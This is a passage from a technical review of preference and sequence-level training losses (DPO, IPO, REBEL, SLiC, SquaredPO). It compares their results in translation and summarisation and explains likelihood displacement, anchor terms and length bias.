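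IPO also uses a squared loss, but it lacks that information, and no model can meet its constant target for all pairs at once. Suppose A is preferred to B, B to C and A to C. With τ = 0.1, IPO sets a target lead of 5 for each pair. But A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, so if those two were 5, the third would be 10. The loss is lowest when A leads B by 3.3, B leads C by 3.3 and A leads C by 6.7, which matches the leads implied by win rates of 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6 for A, B and C. IPO therefore spaces the three candidates evenly, although by task cost A is further from B than B is from C.

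The task loss estimation of Bahdanau and colleagues is less closely related, because it fits each output's score to that output's task loss, without pairs or a reference model. For speech recognition, they split the target by token, giving each token the amount by which it raises the lowest error count still achievable. They derived the method with absolute errors but switched to squared errors, because the gradient of an absolute error stays the same size however close a score is to its target, which made optimisation hard. They left BLEU, which is harder to split among tokens, to future work.

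### REBEL as the closer match

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, combined DPO's growth term with a target that depends on measured quality:

REBEL loss = (G/η − (r(y) − r(y′)))²

Here r is a reward model's score or an automatic metric, and η controls the size of the change. REBEL's derivation matches DPO's until Z(x) cancels. DPO then puts the reward difference into the Bradley–Terry model, whereas REBEL fits it directly. After each round, the trained model becomes the new reference and generates new outputs. Both outputs in a pair can come from the current model, or one can come from a fixed dataset.

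The targets for the running example, with the reward equal to minus the task cost, are as follows.

| Method | What the loss fits | A over B | B over C | A over C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear-regression tuning | Lead | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| IPO (τ = 0.1) | Growth of the lead | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| REBEL (η = 10) | Growth of the lead | 3 | 2 | 5 |

REBEL's targets are those of linear-regression tuning multiplied by η, and the targets for A over B and B over C sum to the target for A over C. On a log-linear model, REBEL matches linear regression as exactly as DPO matches PRO. If linear regression finds the weights w′, REBEL, starting from w₀, finds w₀ + ηw′. Bazrafshan and colleagues mixed old and new weights in the same proportions as PRO, so one of their rounds ranks candidates exactly as REBEL does with η = 1/9, again provided both use the same pairs.

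Gao and colleagues reached this loss through reinforcement learning. They show that if the fit is perfect, each round multiplies every output's probability by exp(ηr) and rescales, which is mirror descent, a standard optimisation method. If the fit is approximate, the method includes natural policy gradient, a classic reinforcement-learning algorithm, as a special case.

In experiments on summarising online posts, REBEL outperformed both DPO and PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for this stage. The comparison with DPO does not isolate the effect of the squared loss, because REBEL also used fresh outputs and a reward model to score them. REBEL's targets depend on the scale of the reward model's scores, so an exaggerated reward difference leads to an exaggerated gap between the outputs' probabilities. IPO avoids that kind of error because it uses only the recorded choice.

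## Does the choice of loss matter, or where the candidates come from?

Unlike the comparison of REBEL with DPO, a few studies have varied only the loss or only the source of the candidates. In these studies, losses of the same general kind perform similarly once researchers tune each one, and how closely the candidates resemble the model's current output often matters more than which of these losses is used.

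### Losses on one translation model

Edunov and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 160,000 German–English sentence pairs, first with likelihood, then for another 10 to 20 passes over the data with one of five sequence losses, using 16 candidates per sentence. They ran each experiment five times with different random starting weights. Each sequence loss also included some token-level likelihood, which a later section covers.

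One baseline used label smoothing, which gives every word in the vocabulary a small share of the target probability to keep the model from becoming overconfident. The "sequence likelihood" loss raises the probability of the pseudo-reference relative to the other candidates.

| Training | BLEU | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | 31.78 | 0.07 |
| Likelihood with label smoothing | 32.23 | 0.10 |
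| Max-margin | 32.55 | 0.09 |
| Multi-margin | 32.59 | 0.07 |
| Sequence likelihood | 32.68 | 0.09 |
| Softmax-margin | 32.71 | 0.07 |
| Expected risk | 32.84 | 0.08 |

All five sequence losses beat both baselines. The best and worst differ by 0.29 points, which is probably more than chance given five runs each, but even the worst beat label smoothing by slightly more (0.32 points). The standard deviations reflect only the random starting weights, so a different test set could still change the order of the losses.

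The starting model made a bigger difference than the loss. Expected risk reached 32.85 when it started from the label-smoothed model and 32.07 from the plain likelihood model. Edunov and colleagues think smoothing helps because it makes the probabilities less sharply peaked. On the weaker recurrent network from the comparison with beam search optimisation, expected risk gained 2.75 points. On a much larger English–French task it gained 0.37, and 0.20 after they improved the network. Gains reported for different losses in different papers are therefore hard to compare.

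### Losses on four summarisation datasets

Zhao and colleagues compared SLiC's four losses on a model with 500 million weights. They scored its summaries of news articles, Reddit posts and chat dialogues with ROUGE, which counts word sequences shared with a human-written summary, much as BLEU does for translations. On average, the rank loss improved the score by 4.27% relative to the fine-tuned model, the margin loss by 3.63%, the list-wise loss by 3.49% and expected reward by 3.47%.

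Zhao and colleagues do not report the variation between runs, so the last three are effectively tied. The rank loss had the best combined ROUGE score on two datasets, came second on another and last on the Reddit posts.

They also varied other parts of the method. Each row below used its own settings, so the gains are comparable only within a row.

| What varied | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
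| Loss | 3.47% (expected reward) | 4.27% (rank) |
| Similarity measure used as judge | 1.64% (token embeddings) | 3.26% (ROUGE) |
| Method of generating candidates | 3.26% (diverse beam search) | 3.70% (beam search) |
| How they chose the starting checkpoint | 3.96% (by ROUGE) | 4.93% (by prediction of held-out text) |

The measure used to judge candidates had the largest effect. Token embeddings, which represent each word without its context, gave about half the gain of either ROUGE or SLiC's usual context-aware measure. The starting checkpoint again mattered slightly more than the loss.

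The same expected risk formula ranked first in the translation comparison but last in SLiC. One possible reason is that Edunov and colleagues normalised their scores by length and SLiC did not, so in SLiC a single candidate could take nearly all the probability. Neither group tested this explanation, but the reversal is a good reason not to read either table as a general ranking of losses.

### Preference losses after separate tuning

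*Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) treats DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC's hinge as one loss with an interchangeable part. Each applies a convex function to βG, where G is the growth in the preferred output's lead. Training starts at G = 0, and near that point DPO's loss is approximately

−log σ(βG) ≈ log 2 − βG/2 + β²G²/8

Apart from a constant, the right-hand side equals (β²/8)(G − 2/β)². This is IPO's squared loss with a target of 2/β, so the two methods behave nearly the same at first. They diverge as G grows. At G = 2/β, the squared loss has zero gradient, while DPO's gradient is still about a quarter of its initial size. The approximation does not cover the hinge loss.

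The paper tests six such losses on summarisation, using models with fewer than a billion weights. A preference model with 11 billion weights labelled the training pairs and also judged the results. The best win rates were similar for all six losses and came at a similar divergence from the reference model. The squared loss did best with β near 1 and most of the others with β near 10, so a comparison at a single β could have made either group look better. When a prompted PaLM 2 model judged the summaries instead, the losses again performed about equally, and the choice of β had more effect.

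In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They tuned eight losses separately, usually trying at least six values of β and several learning rates. Four of the losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the two outputs' scores. ORPO compares the odds of the two outputs instead of their probabilities. The other four are pointwise, meaning they also push each output's score up or down regardless of the gap between the two.

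The table gives win rates for Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, after training on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and for a 3B model on summarising Reddit posts, which is an easier task. Before preference training, the 8B model scored 2.6% and the 3B model 35.6%.

| Loss | Type | Arena-Hard, 8B | Summaries, 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0% | 91.2% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1% | 91.4% |
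| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5% | 91.6% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9% | 90.2% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3% | 92.6% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1% | 91.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2% | 91.4% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5% | 87.2% |

On Arena-Hard, the four pairwise losses score within 2.5 points of each other, and each score is uncertain by nearly two points either way. All four beat all four pointwise losses. That would happen by chance only once in 70 times, because there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight losses come out on top. Mistral 7B showed the same split. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, a 14B model showed it too, but a 7B model did not. On the easy summaries, only ASFT did clearly worse than the other losses.

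Tuning could change the results by far more than these differences. The original ORPO and ASFT losses have no β. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it, ASFT's win rate on the summaries rose by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. The best setting also varied between tasks. For DPO, the best β was 0.05 for the summaries and 0.003 for the 8B model. These results are a reason for some caution about the gains of two to six points that Sun and colleagues reported from giving each pair its own margin.

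### Why the pairwise losses end up close together

Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves a pairwise loss unchanged. It changes a pointwise loss, even though the ranking of the outputs stays the same. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise training uses model capacity on these shifts, leaving less for difficult pairs. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones it has too little to make progress with either type of loss. They support this explanation with small controlled experiments, but it remains a hypothesis for large models.

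The same distinction fits the older results. The five sequence losses in the translation comparison and the four in SLiC don't change when every candidate's score rises by the same amount, so in this respect they belong with the pairwise losses, even those that use more than two candidates. Neither comparison included a method such as Bahdanau and colleagues' task loss estimation, which gives each output its own target and might have done worse.

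Losses that give similar results can still differ in form. Gaikwad's classification puts DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF in three different groups. Even two losses in the same group can produce different models, because the classification is based on how losses rank outputs, not on the strength of each update. DPO's group also includes online methods, so the classification does not show how much the source of the candidates matters.

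### Fresh and fixed candidates

Edunov and colleagues tested whether it matters when the candidates are generated, using expected risk and five candidates per sentence. When the current model generated new candidates each time a sentence came up in training, BLEU rose from 32.21 to 32.85. With candidates generated once before training, it rose to 32.44, about a third of the gain. But training with fixed candidates processed text 26 times as fast, because generating a translation token by token is much slower than scoring an existing one.

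Edunov and colleagues think fixed candidates become stale. After a single update, the model may separate them perfectly, and they then no longer reveal its new mistakes. Macherey and colleagues had run into a more extreme form of the same problem in their first round of tuning on 50-best lists.

Beam search produced better training candidates than sampling at every candidate set size that Edunov and colleagues tried. Beam search also had a small advantage in SLiC. Zhao and colleagues found slightly better results when they generated the training candidates with the same method the finished model would use. This suggests that candidates are most useful when they resemble the outputs the system will produce.

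Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran a more thorough test on preference data. They trained models with 770 million weights on four datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations, and used IPO's loss throughout. An 11-billion-weight preference model, instead of human annotators, labelled the pairs and judged the trained models. Offline runs trained directly on the labelled pairs. Online runs used a smaller preference model, trained on the same pairs, to rate fresh outputs, so both kinds of run had the same information about preferences.

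Online runs generally won more comparisons than offline runs at the same divergence from the starting model. Their best results were higher on all four datasets, with the largest differences on summaries and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried many more settings for the offline runs, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

The researchers then tested whether online runs did better simply because they included a wider range of outputs. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model on the pairs in random order. Training in the original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. In random order, the pairs were little better than the ordinary offline data, except on the chatbot conversations, where they did nearly as well as the online run. The shuffled pairs also kept the smaller preference model's labels, so better labels cannot be the main reason for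 the online advantage.

Another possibility was that the offline outputs were too poor. Tang and colleagues therefore generated pairs with the finished online model, which wrote much better outputs, and had the large preference model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly. Training worked better when at least one output in each pair came from the starting model. Evidently, good outputs help little in this kind of training if the model being trained is unlikely to write anything like them.

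Telling good outputs from bad ones did not help much either. The offline models learned to identify the preferred output in 60–70% of the original pairs, while the online models stayed at about 50% or below but wrote better answers. This may also explain why changing the loss on fixed pairs achieves so little, since fitting those pairs better does not necessarily improve what the model writes.

The need for fresh candidates depends partly on the loss. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with likelihood training on the better output of each pair, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. That loss only raises the probability of the better outputs, so it may matter less whether the model would still generate the worse ones.

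### How well the old and new results agree

Findings on losses in machine translation and preference fine-tuning agree well. Losses based on score differences performed similarly whether outputs were scored with BLEU, ROUGE or a large language model, and no ranking of these losses held across studies. The main exception is the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses, which could not have shown up in the translation comparisons.

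The agreement on candidates is weaker. The translation result comes from one loss on one small dataset, and the online advantage of 0.41 BLEU is not much larger than the 0.29 BLEU gap between the best and worst losses. Tang and colleagues present most of their results as curves, so there is no single number to compare with these. Gorbatovski and colleagues used only offline data and warn that their conclusions may not carry over to online training. None of these studies tested a full set of preference losses with both fresh and fixed candidates, so the two effects could interact in ways that nobody has measured.

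The scoring methods also differ in a way that should favour fresh candidates in translation. BLEU scores a new translation as reliably as an old one, whereas the smaller preference model in Tang and colleagues' experiments became less accurate as the trained model moved away from the original data. Online training still outperformed offline training in those experiments, which makes this result more convincing than the size of the models alone would suggest.

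Larger models might need fresh candidates less. When Tang and colleagues increased the trained model to 3 and then 11 billion weights, the gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly, and they could not tell whether it would eventually close. The largest models in these comparisons are small by 2026 standards.

Tang and colleagues compared the methods at equal divergence, which leaves out the computation needed to generate outputs. Offline training might look better if the methods were given equal computing budgets. A small amount of shuffling did no harm in their experiments, which suggests candidates can be slightly out of date. Edunov and colleagues had proposed regenerating candidates only every few batches, or mixing old and new ones as MERT did.

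## Why does the preferred output become less likely, and was this known?

Training on preference pairs often makes a model less likely to write the outputs that people preferred. The loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between two scores. For example, DPO training with β = 0.1 on the pair A over B from the running example might move A's log probability from −10 to −12 and B's from −6 to −11. A goes from 4 behind B to 1 behind, so G, the growth in A's lead, is 3. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.554, even though A is now about seven times less likely than at the start.

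B is about 150 times less likely. The pair began with 0.25% of the total probability and has lost nearly all of it. The probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, so other outputs have gained what A and B lost. Those outputs may be good paraphrases of A, or they may include C, the worst of the three candidates, but the training loss for this pair is the same either way.

Most of the losses described so far share this weakness, because they don't change when every score in the candidate set shifts by the same amount. DPO's reference model doesn't prevent the preferred output from becoming less likely. The objective behind DPO does penalise divergence from the reference model over all outputs, but the term that depends on the other outputs, log Z(x), cancels when the loss subtracts one reward from the other.

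### Why both scores fall

This explains why the loss can decrease even when A becomes less likely, but not why A becomes less likely. The DPO gradient pushes A's score up exactly as hard as it pushes B's down, but both scores depend on the same network weights, so each push also moves the other score. The table shows an invented example.

| Push | Change in A's log probability | Change in B's log probability |
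| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise A | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Lower B | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Both together | −0.5 | −1.0 |

A's lead over B grows by 0.5, as the loss requires, and A falls anyway.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log probability of the preferred outputs while the training loss also falls. Each output has a gradient, the direction of weight change that raises its log probability fastest. For one pair and very small training steps, their analysis shows that A becomes less likely when the overlap between the two gradients (1.5 in the table) exceeds the squared length of A's own gradient (1.0). The overlap tends to be large when the network represents the two outputs in similar ways, so the risk is greatest for those pairs.

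### Earlier cases in translation

Translation researchers had already seen problems with losses that depend only on the candidate set. In Macherey and colleagues' first round of MERT tuning, for example, the new weights favoured bad translations that were not on the candidate lists.

Edunov and colleagues described a problem closer to likelihood displacement. They left the human translation out of the candidate set because including it could lead to solutions they called degenerate, in which nearly all outputs have low probabilities. The loss does not penalize these solutions, because the human translation still scores highest within the set. The damage also compounds, because the model generates its own candidates and these get worse as its probabilities do.

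Shen and colleagues had included the human translation and still made large gains. Neither group explains the difference, but their set-ups suggest some reasons, one of which is the number of candidates. Suppose the model's own translations have an average cost of 0.7, the human translation has a cost of 0, and all have equal weight. Adding the human translation to 100 samples lowers the mean cost only to 0.693. With 16 samples the mean falls to 0.659, and with 5 it falls to 0.583. Training makes outputs with above-mean cost less likely, so when the mean is lower, more of the model's better outputs become less likely. This effect is strongest in small sets.

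The losses also differ in how strongly they respond to log probabilities. Edunov and colleagues' length normalisation is equivalent to an α of 1/n for an output of n tokens, or 0.05 for 20 tokens, which is ten times the 0.005 that Shen and colleagues used. Edunov and colleagues also took their candidates from beam search, so the outputs that the loss pushed down were those the model was most likely to produce. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them by changing one setting at a time.

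### Anchor terms before DPO

The usual remedy was an anchor term, which makes the loss depend on the actual level of some probabilities. Edunov and colleagues tried three ways of combining expected risk with label-smoothed likelihood training on the human translation. The *weighted* version added the two losses, weighting likelihood by 0.3 and risk by 0.7. The *constrained* version used the risk loss for a sentence if the current model predicted the human translation at least as well as a frozen baseline model did, and the likelihood loss otherwise. The third version chose between the losses at random. All runs used five candidates per sentence.

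| Training | BLEU |
| --- | --- |
| Likelihood only | 32.21 |
| Risk only | 32.45 |
| Random choice | 32.61 |
| Constrained | 32.79 |
| Weighted | 32.85 |

Risk alone gained 0.24 points over likelihood and the weighted version gained 0.64, so the anchor contributed more than half of the total gain. The difference between the weighted and constrained versions is too small to mean much, since repeated runs of these models typically varied by almost 0.1 points. On a headline-writing task, the weighted version also beat risk alone on all three versions of ROUGE, by 0.08 to 0.71 points.

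Zhao and colleagues tested two anchors in SLiC. One was ordinary likelihood training on the human-written target, and the other was a KL divergence term that kept the model's token predictions on that target close to those of the fine-tuned starting model. SLiC improved the average ROUGE score by 3.48% without an anchor, 4.06% with the likelihood term and 4.09% with the divergence term. The 4.09% figure is less certain because the table lists identical Reddit results for no anchor and for the divergence term, possibly because of a copying error.

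SLiC kept about 85% of its gain without any anchor, so its training did not collapse. One likely reason is that its hinge loss ignores pairs that already meet the margin. Zhao and colleagues also mention an earlier summarisation system by Paulus and colleagues that fared worse without an anchor. When it was trained with reinforcement learning on ROUGE alone, its summaries were not always readable, and a mixed objective worked better.

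So translation and summarisation researchers knew the remedy, and Edunov and colleagues had described an extreme form of the problem. But these comparisons measured BLEU and ROUGE, so they show that an anchor improves the output, not how far the probability of good candidates would have fallen without one. Tracking that probability became common only with DPO, and several groups reported falls in 2024.

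### Experiments with one-word answers

Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement needs long outputs or large datasets. They showed a model a statement, asked whether it would say something like that, and trained it with DPO to prefer one single-token answer over another. Each run used one prompt and 100 training steps. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability at any point in training, averaged over up to ten runs, and lists notable tokens that gained probability. Words that differ only in capitalization or a leading space are different tokens, so "Yes" can lose probability to "yes".

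| Model | Preferred over rejected | Fall in the preferred answer's probability | Gaining tokens with a similar meaning | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Yes, yes | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | No | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Yes, yes | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, No | yes, Yeah |
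| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes, Yes | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The probability went to variants of the preferred answer when the two answers had opposite meanings, but when they had similar meanings, some of it went to answers that meant the opposite. Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* if the outputs that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse.

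The more detailed results make the catastrophic cases look less severe, because the shift to the opposite meaning was mostly temporary in these runs. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose in all eight stable runs, by an average of 0.40 after five steps. By step 25, however, nearly all the tokens with the largest gains were forms of "no". For Llama-3-8B, after five steps, "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were each among the tokens with the largest gains in only one of five runs. By step 100, the probability of "Sure" was 0.86 above its starting value.

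IPO showed the same effect, often more weakly. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell only from 0.99 to 0.95. But when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01, and "Yes" again became more likely. IPO needed a learning rate ten times lower than DPO's to train stably, so the smaller falls don't show that its squared loss is safer.

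### Why similar outputs cause the largest falls

A language model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers called a *hidden embedding*. Each token also has its own list, called its *unembedding*, and the token's score is the dot product of the two. Razin and colleagues proved that when the preferred and rejected outputs are single tokens, training raises another token's log probability more if its unembedding aligns better with the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

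Suppose each unembedding is a single number that measures how negative a word is, with 3 for "Never", 2 for "No" and −2 for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction 2 − 3 = −1. One unit of movement changes the score of "Never" by −3, of "No" by −2 and of "Yes" by +2. "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but "Yes" gains on both.

The preferred output could also become less likely in the linear translation models. In the MIRA example, a full-sized step gave A its required lead over B but raised C's score even more. A's lead over B grew from −1 to 3, but its share of probability among the three candidates fell from 27% to 2%. A later update can correct this if C is on the candidate list, but in standard DPO, C may never appear in a training pair.

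For outputs of several tokens, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Let S₊ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred output, and S₋ the same sum for the rejected output. Then

CHES = S₊·S₋ − S₊·S₊

If S₊ is (3, 1) and S₋ is (4, 2), the score is 14 − 10 = 4. If S₋ is (−1, 3) instead, the score is 0 − 10 = −10. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred output's probability. Like the gradient condition, the formula subtracts the preferred output's own size from the overlap between the two outputs. The exact result multiplies each pair of positions by its own coefficient, and CHES simplifies this by setting every coefficient to 1. In the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked, about 69% of the coefficients were positive.

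Razin and colleagues tested the simplified score, CHES, on the UltraFeedback dataset. They ranked its pairs by score, took five groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The preferred outputs' log probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Results were similar on a second dataset and with IPO. Computing the scores takes one pass through the data, so developers can identify pairs likely to cause the drop before training.

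### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The most worrying result in Razin and colleagues' paper concerns safety training. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt. An automatic judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both answers had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

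After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals dropped similarly on unseen prompts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result. For more than 70% of the prompts, the preferred and dispreferred answers were both refusals, which resembles training a model to say "No" rather than "Never". Training lowered the probability of the preferred refusals, and the models complied with more unsafe requests.

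The experiment was small, with about 370 training prompts and a dozen weight updates. Razin and colleagues also used the highest learning rate that kept training stable, and a lower rate might have done less damage. Still, a standard training procedure had the opposite of its intended effect while the loss fell normally.

They compared three remedies. Adding a likelihood term for the preferred answers prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, fewer than 20 pairs, raised refusal rates further than the likelihood term did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Training on answers from other models, with one human-labelled refusal and one non-refusal per prompt, also avoided displacement.

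Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have the highest CHES scores, and training on either kind of pair alone reduced refusals. A simpler filter that keeps only pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal might therefore do about as well, without embeddings. CHES would be more useful for data without refusal labels.

PRO also filtered pairs, keeping only those with a large difference in BLEU+1. But its filter compared the candidates' quality, whereas CHES compares how the model represents them, and two outputs can be similar in one respect but not the other.

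### When displacement does no harm

A fall in the preferred output's probability is often harmless. A long answer has a tiny probability to begin with, so the model would almost never reproduce it word for word. In the opening example, A starts at about 0.005%. If its probability moves to paraphrases or better answers, the user loses nothing. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has made many models better at following instructions, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting.

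The risk is greater when few answers are acceptable. Most possible answers to a mathematics problem are wrong, so any probability a correct solution loses is likely to go to an incorrect one. Razin and colleagues cite several studies in which DPO reduced accuracy on mathematics and reasoning. They consider this a form of catastrophic displacement, although accuracy tests don't directly measure where the probability went.

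### Other explanations

Razin and colleagues tested several alternative causes proposed by other researchers. Pal and colleagues had blamed pairs that differ by only a few words, and had shown in controlled settings that such pairs can cause displacement. But when Razin and colleagues grouped the UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, the preferred outputs became more likely in almost every group. Edit distance therefore doesn't predict which ordinary pairs cause displacement.

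Tajwar and colleagues had also suspected that similar outputs were a cause, along with limited model capacity and training on many examples at once. Neither of the last two is necessary, because in the one-word experiments a model with eight billion weights showed the effect when trained on a single prompt. Training on more examples can still make the effect worse. This happens when the preferred answer to one prompt is the rejected answer to another, but Razin and colleagues prove that it can also happen without such a conflict. Displacement also occurred in models that had skipped the usual fine-tuning before DPO, although some researchers had suggested that this fine-tuning was a cause.

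Ren and Sutherland proposed a *squeezing effect*, in which lowering the probability of a rejected output shifts that probability mainly to outputs that are already likely. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. If training eliminates one of the 10% tokens and the other two keep their proportions, the most likely token gains 8.9 percentage points and the remaining one gains 1.1.

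Ren and Sutherland studied a linear model in which the hidden embedding stays fixed and every token has its own weights. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token can never lose probability in that model, because the upward push on it outweighs any squeezing. Squeezing may still help determine which outputs gain probability, but it cannot fully explain why the preferred output loses it. Changes in the hidden embedding, which all tokens share, make displacement possible in this setting.

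### Anchor terms in preference losses

Many preference losses now add −λ·log P(y₊) to the pairwise loss, where y₊ is the preferred output and λ sets the term's weight. One of them, contrastive preference optimization, was developed for translation. Razin and colleagues prove that the added term always pushes the preferred output's probability up, by an amount proportional to λ and to the squared length of that output's gradient.

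In the invented table above, the pairwise loss lowers A by 0.5. An anchor half as strong as the pairwise push raises A by 0.5, which cancels the fall. But it also raises B by 0.75, so A's lead grows by only 0.25 instead of 0.5. When two outputs are very similar, anchoring one slows their separation. This may partly explain why removing similar pairs worked better than adding a likelihood term in the refusal experiment.

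The anchor is essentially Edunov and colleagues' weighted objective. The main change is that the target is the preferred output instead of a human translation from outside the candidate set. Pal and colleagues' DPOP resembles Edunov and colleagues' constrained objective. DPOP gives extra weight to the preferred output's log probability, but only while that log probability is below its initial value. The constrained objective applies almost the same test, switching to likelihood training for any human translation that the model predicts worse than a frozen baseline does. DPOP keeps the pairwise loss active while it applies the extra weight, whereas the constrained objective drops the risk loss for that sentence.

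### A different divergence

A newer remedy changes the penalty from which DPO is derived. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, consider penalties of the form

Σ P_ref(y) · f(t), where t = P(y) / P_ref(y)

The KL divergence in DPO corresponds to f(t) = t·log t. Earlier work extended DPO to other convex functions. Pipano and colleagues prove that f need not be convex, provided its slope goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero and it meets some mild smoothness conditions.

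They also prove that DPO's loss follows both from the usual objective, which penalises divergence over all outputs, and from one that penalises divergence only on the outputs in the training data. Under the second objective, the penalty on a training output is smallest when t, the ratio of its new probability to its original one, is at the value where f is lowest. Probability can move to outputs outside the training data without penalty. If any of those outputs has at least as high a reward as the training outputs, the best solution reduces every training output to that fraction of its original probability or less. For DPO the fraction is 1/e, or about 37%.

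This doesn't prove that DPO training actually heads for that solution, but it does show that the loss fails to rule it out. Pipano and colleagues therefore recommend functions whose lowest point is at t = 1 or above. They prove that this condition is necessary to avoid the problem but not that it is sufficient. Their own choice is f(t) = ½(log t)², which gives the SquaredPO loss:

L = −log σ(β·(log t₊)/t₊ − β·(log t₋)/t₋)

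They describe this as DPO with a β that increases as an output's probability falls. Suppose β is 0.01, the value in their experiments, and B's log probability has fallen by 6 while A's has not changed. In DPO, βG is only 0.06, and the push on the pair is still 97% of its initial strength. In SquaredPO, the corresponding number is 0.01 × 6 × 403, or about 24, and the push is practically zero, so training on this pair no longer lowers A's probability along with B's.

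SquaredPO is therefore not another form of anchor term, since it has no separate reward for keeping A likely. In fact, its loss is lower when A has fallen by 1 and B by 2 than when A has not changed and B has fallen by 1, while DPO assigns both cases the same loss. In practice, SquaredPO probably works more like a hinge, by weakening its push on a pair early.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with those of the starting model after one, two and four passes over the data. The table also includes χPO, an earlier method by Huang and colleagues that adds a second penalty alongside the KL divergence.

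| Method | Value of t where f is lowest | Win rate, 1 pass | Win rate, 2 passes | Win rate, 4 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.37 | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| χPO | 0.57 | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| SquaredPO | 1 | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

After two and four passes, the methods rank as the theory predicts. But SquaredPO never did much better than the starting model, so the experiment shows that it avoids damage, not that it teaches the model much. After one pass, the three methods were also nearly tied on two general chat benchmarks. Pipano and colleagues did not tune SquaredPO's settings, and doing so might improve it.

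SquaredPO changed the probabilities partly as intended. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Preferred summaries still became less likely on average under SquaredPO, but by much less than under DPO.

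## Why do outputs become too short or too long?

Sequence-level training can also change the length of a model's outputs. Translation systems mostly produced outputs that were too short, while preference fine-tuning mostly makes answers longer. This can happen because the score favours outputs of a certain length, because the judge rewards them, or because one side of the training pairs is usually longer than the other. A remedy for one of these causes often does little to fix the others.

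### How the score favours short translations

Every additional token lowers the total log probability, so B outranks the better but longer A in the running example. A model could compensate by giving the end marker a very low probability early in the sentence. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, explain why this is hard. A full translation outranks the empty one only if its total log probability stays higher, so the model has to predict how improbable the whole translation will be before generating the first word. In their example, the empty translation scored −10.1, and the correct translation's score had fallen below that by the third step.

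Ordinary beam search hides the problem because its beam is narrow. The empty translation in the example ranked only 622nd at the start, so the search drops it immediately. Wider beams keep such outputs, so translations get shorter and worse. The table gives results for a Russian–English system. The length ratio is the total length of the outputs divided by the total length of the human translations.

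| Correction | BLEU, beam of 10 | Length ratio, beam of 10 | BLEU, beam of 1,000 | Length ratio, beam of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.9 | 0.90 | 3.7 | 0.31 |
| Length normalisation | 26.2 | 0.96 | 25.3 | 1.02 |
| Word reward | 26.5 | 0.98 | 25.7 | 1.02 |

With the wide beam and no correction, 37.3% of the translations were empty. Both corrections recover almost all of the lost quality, which is good evidence that wide beams do harm mostly through their effect on length.

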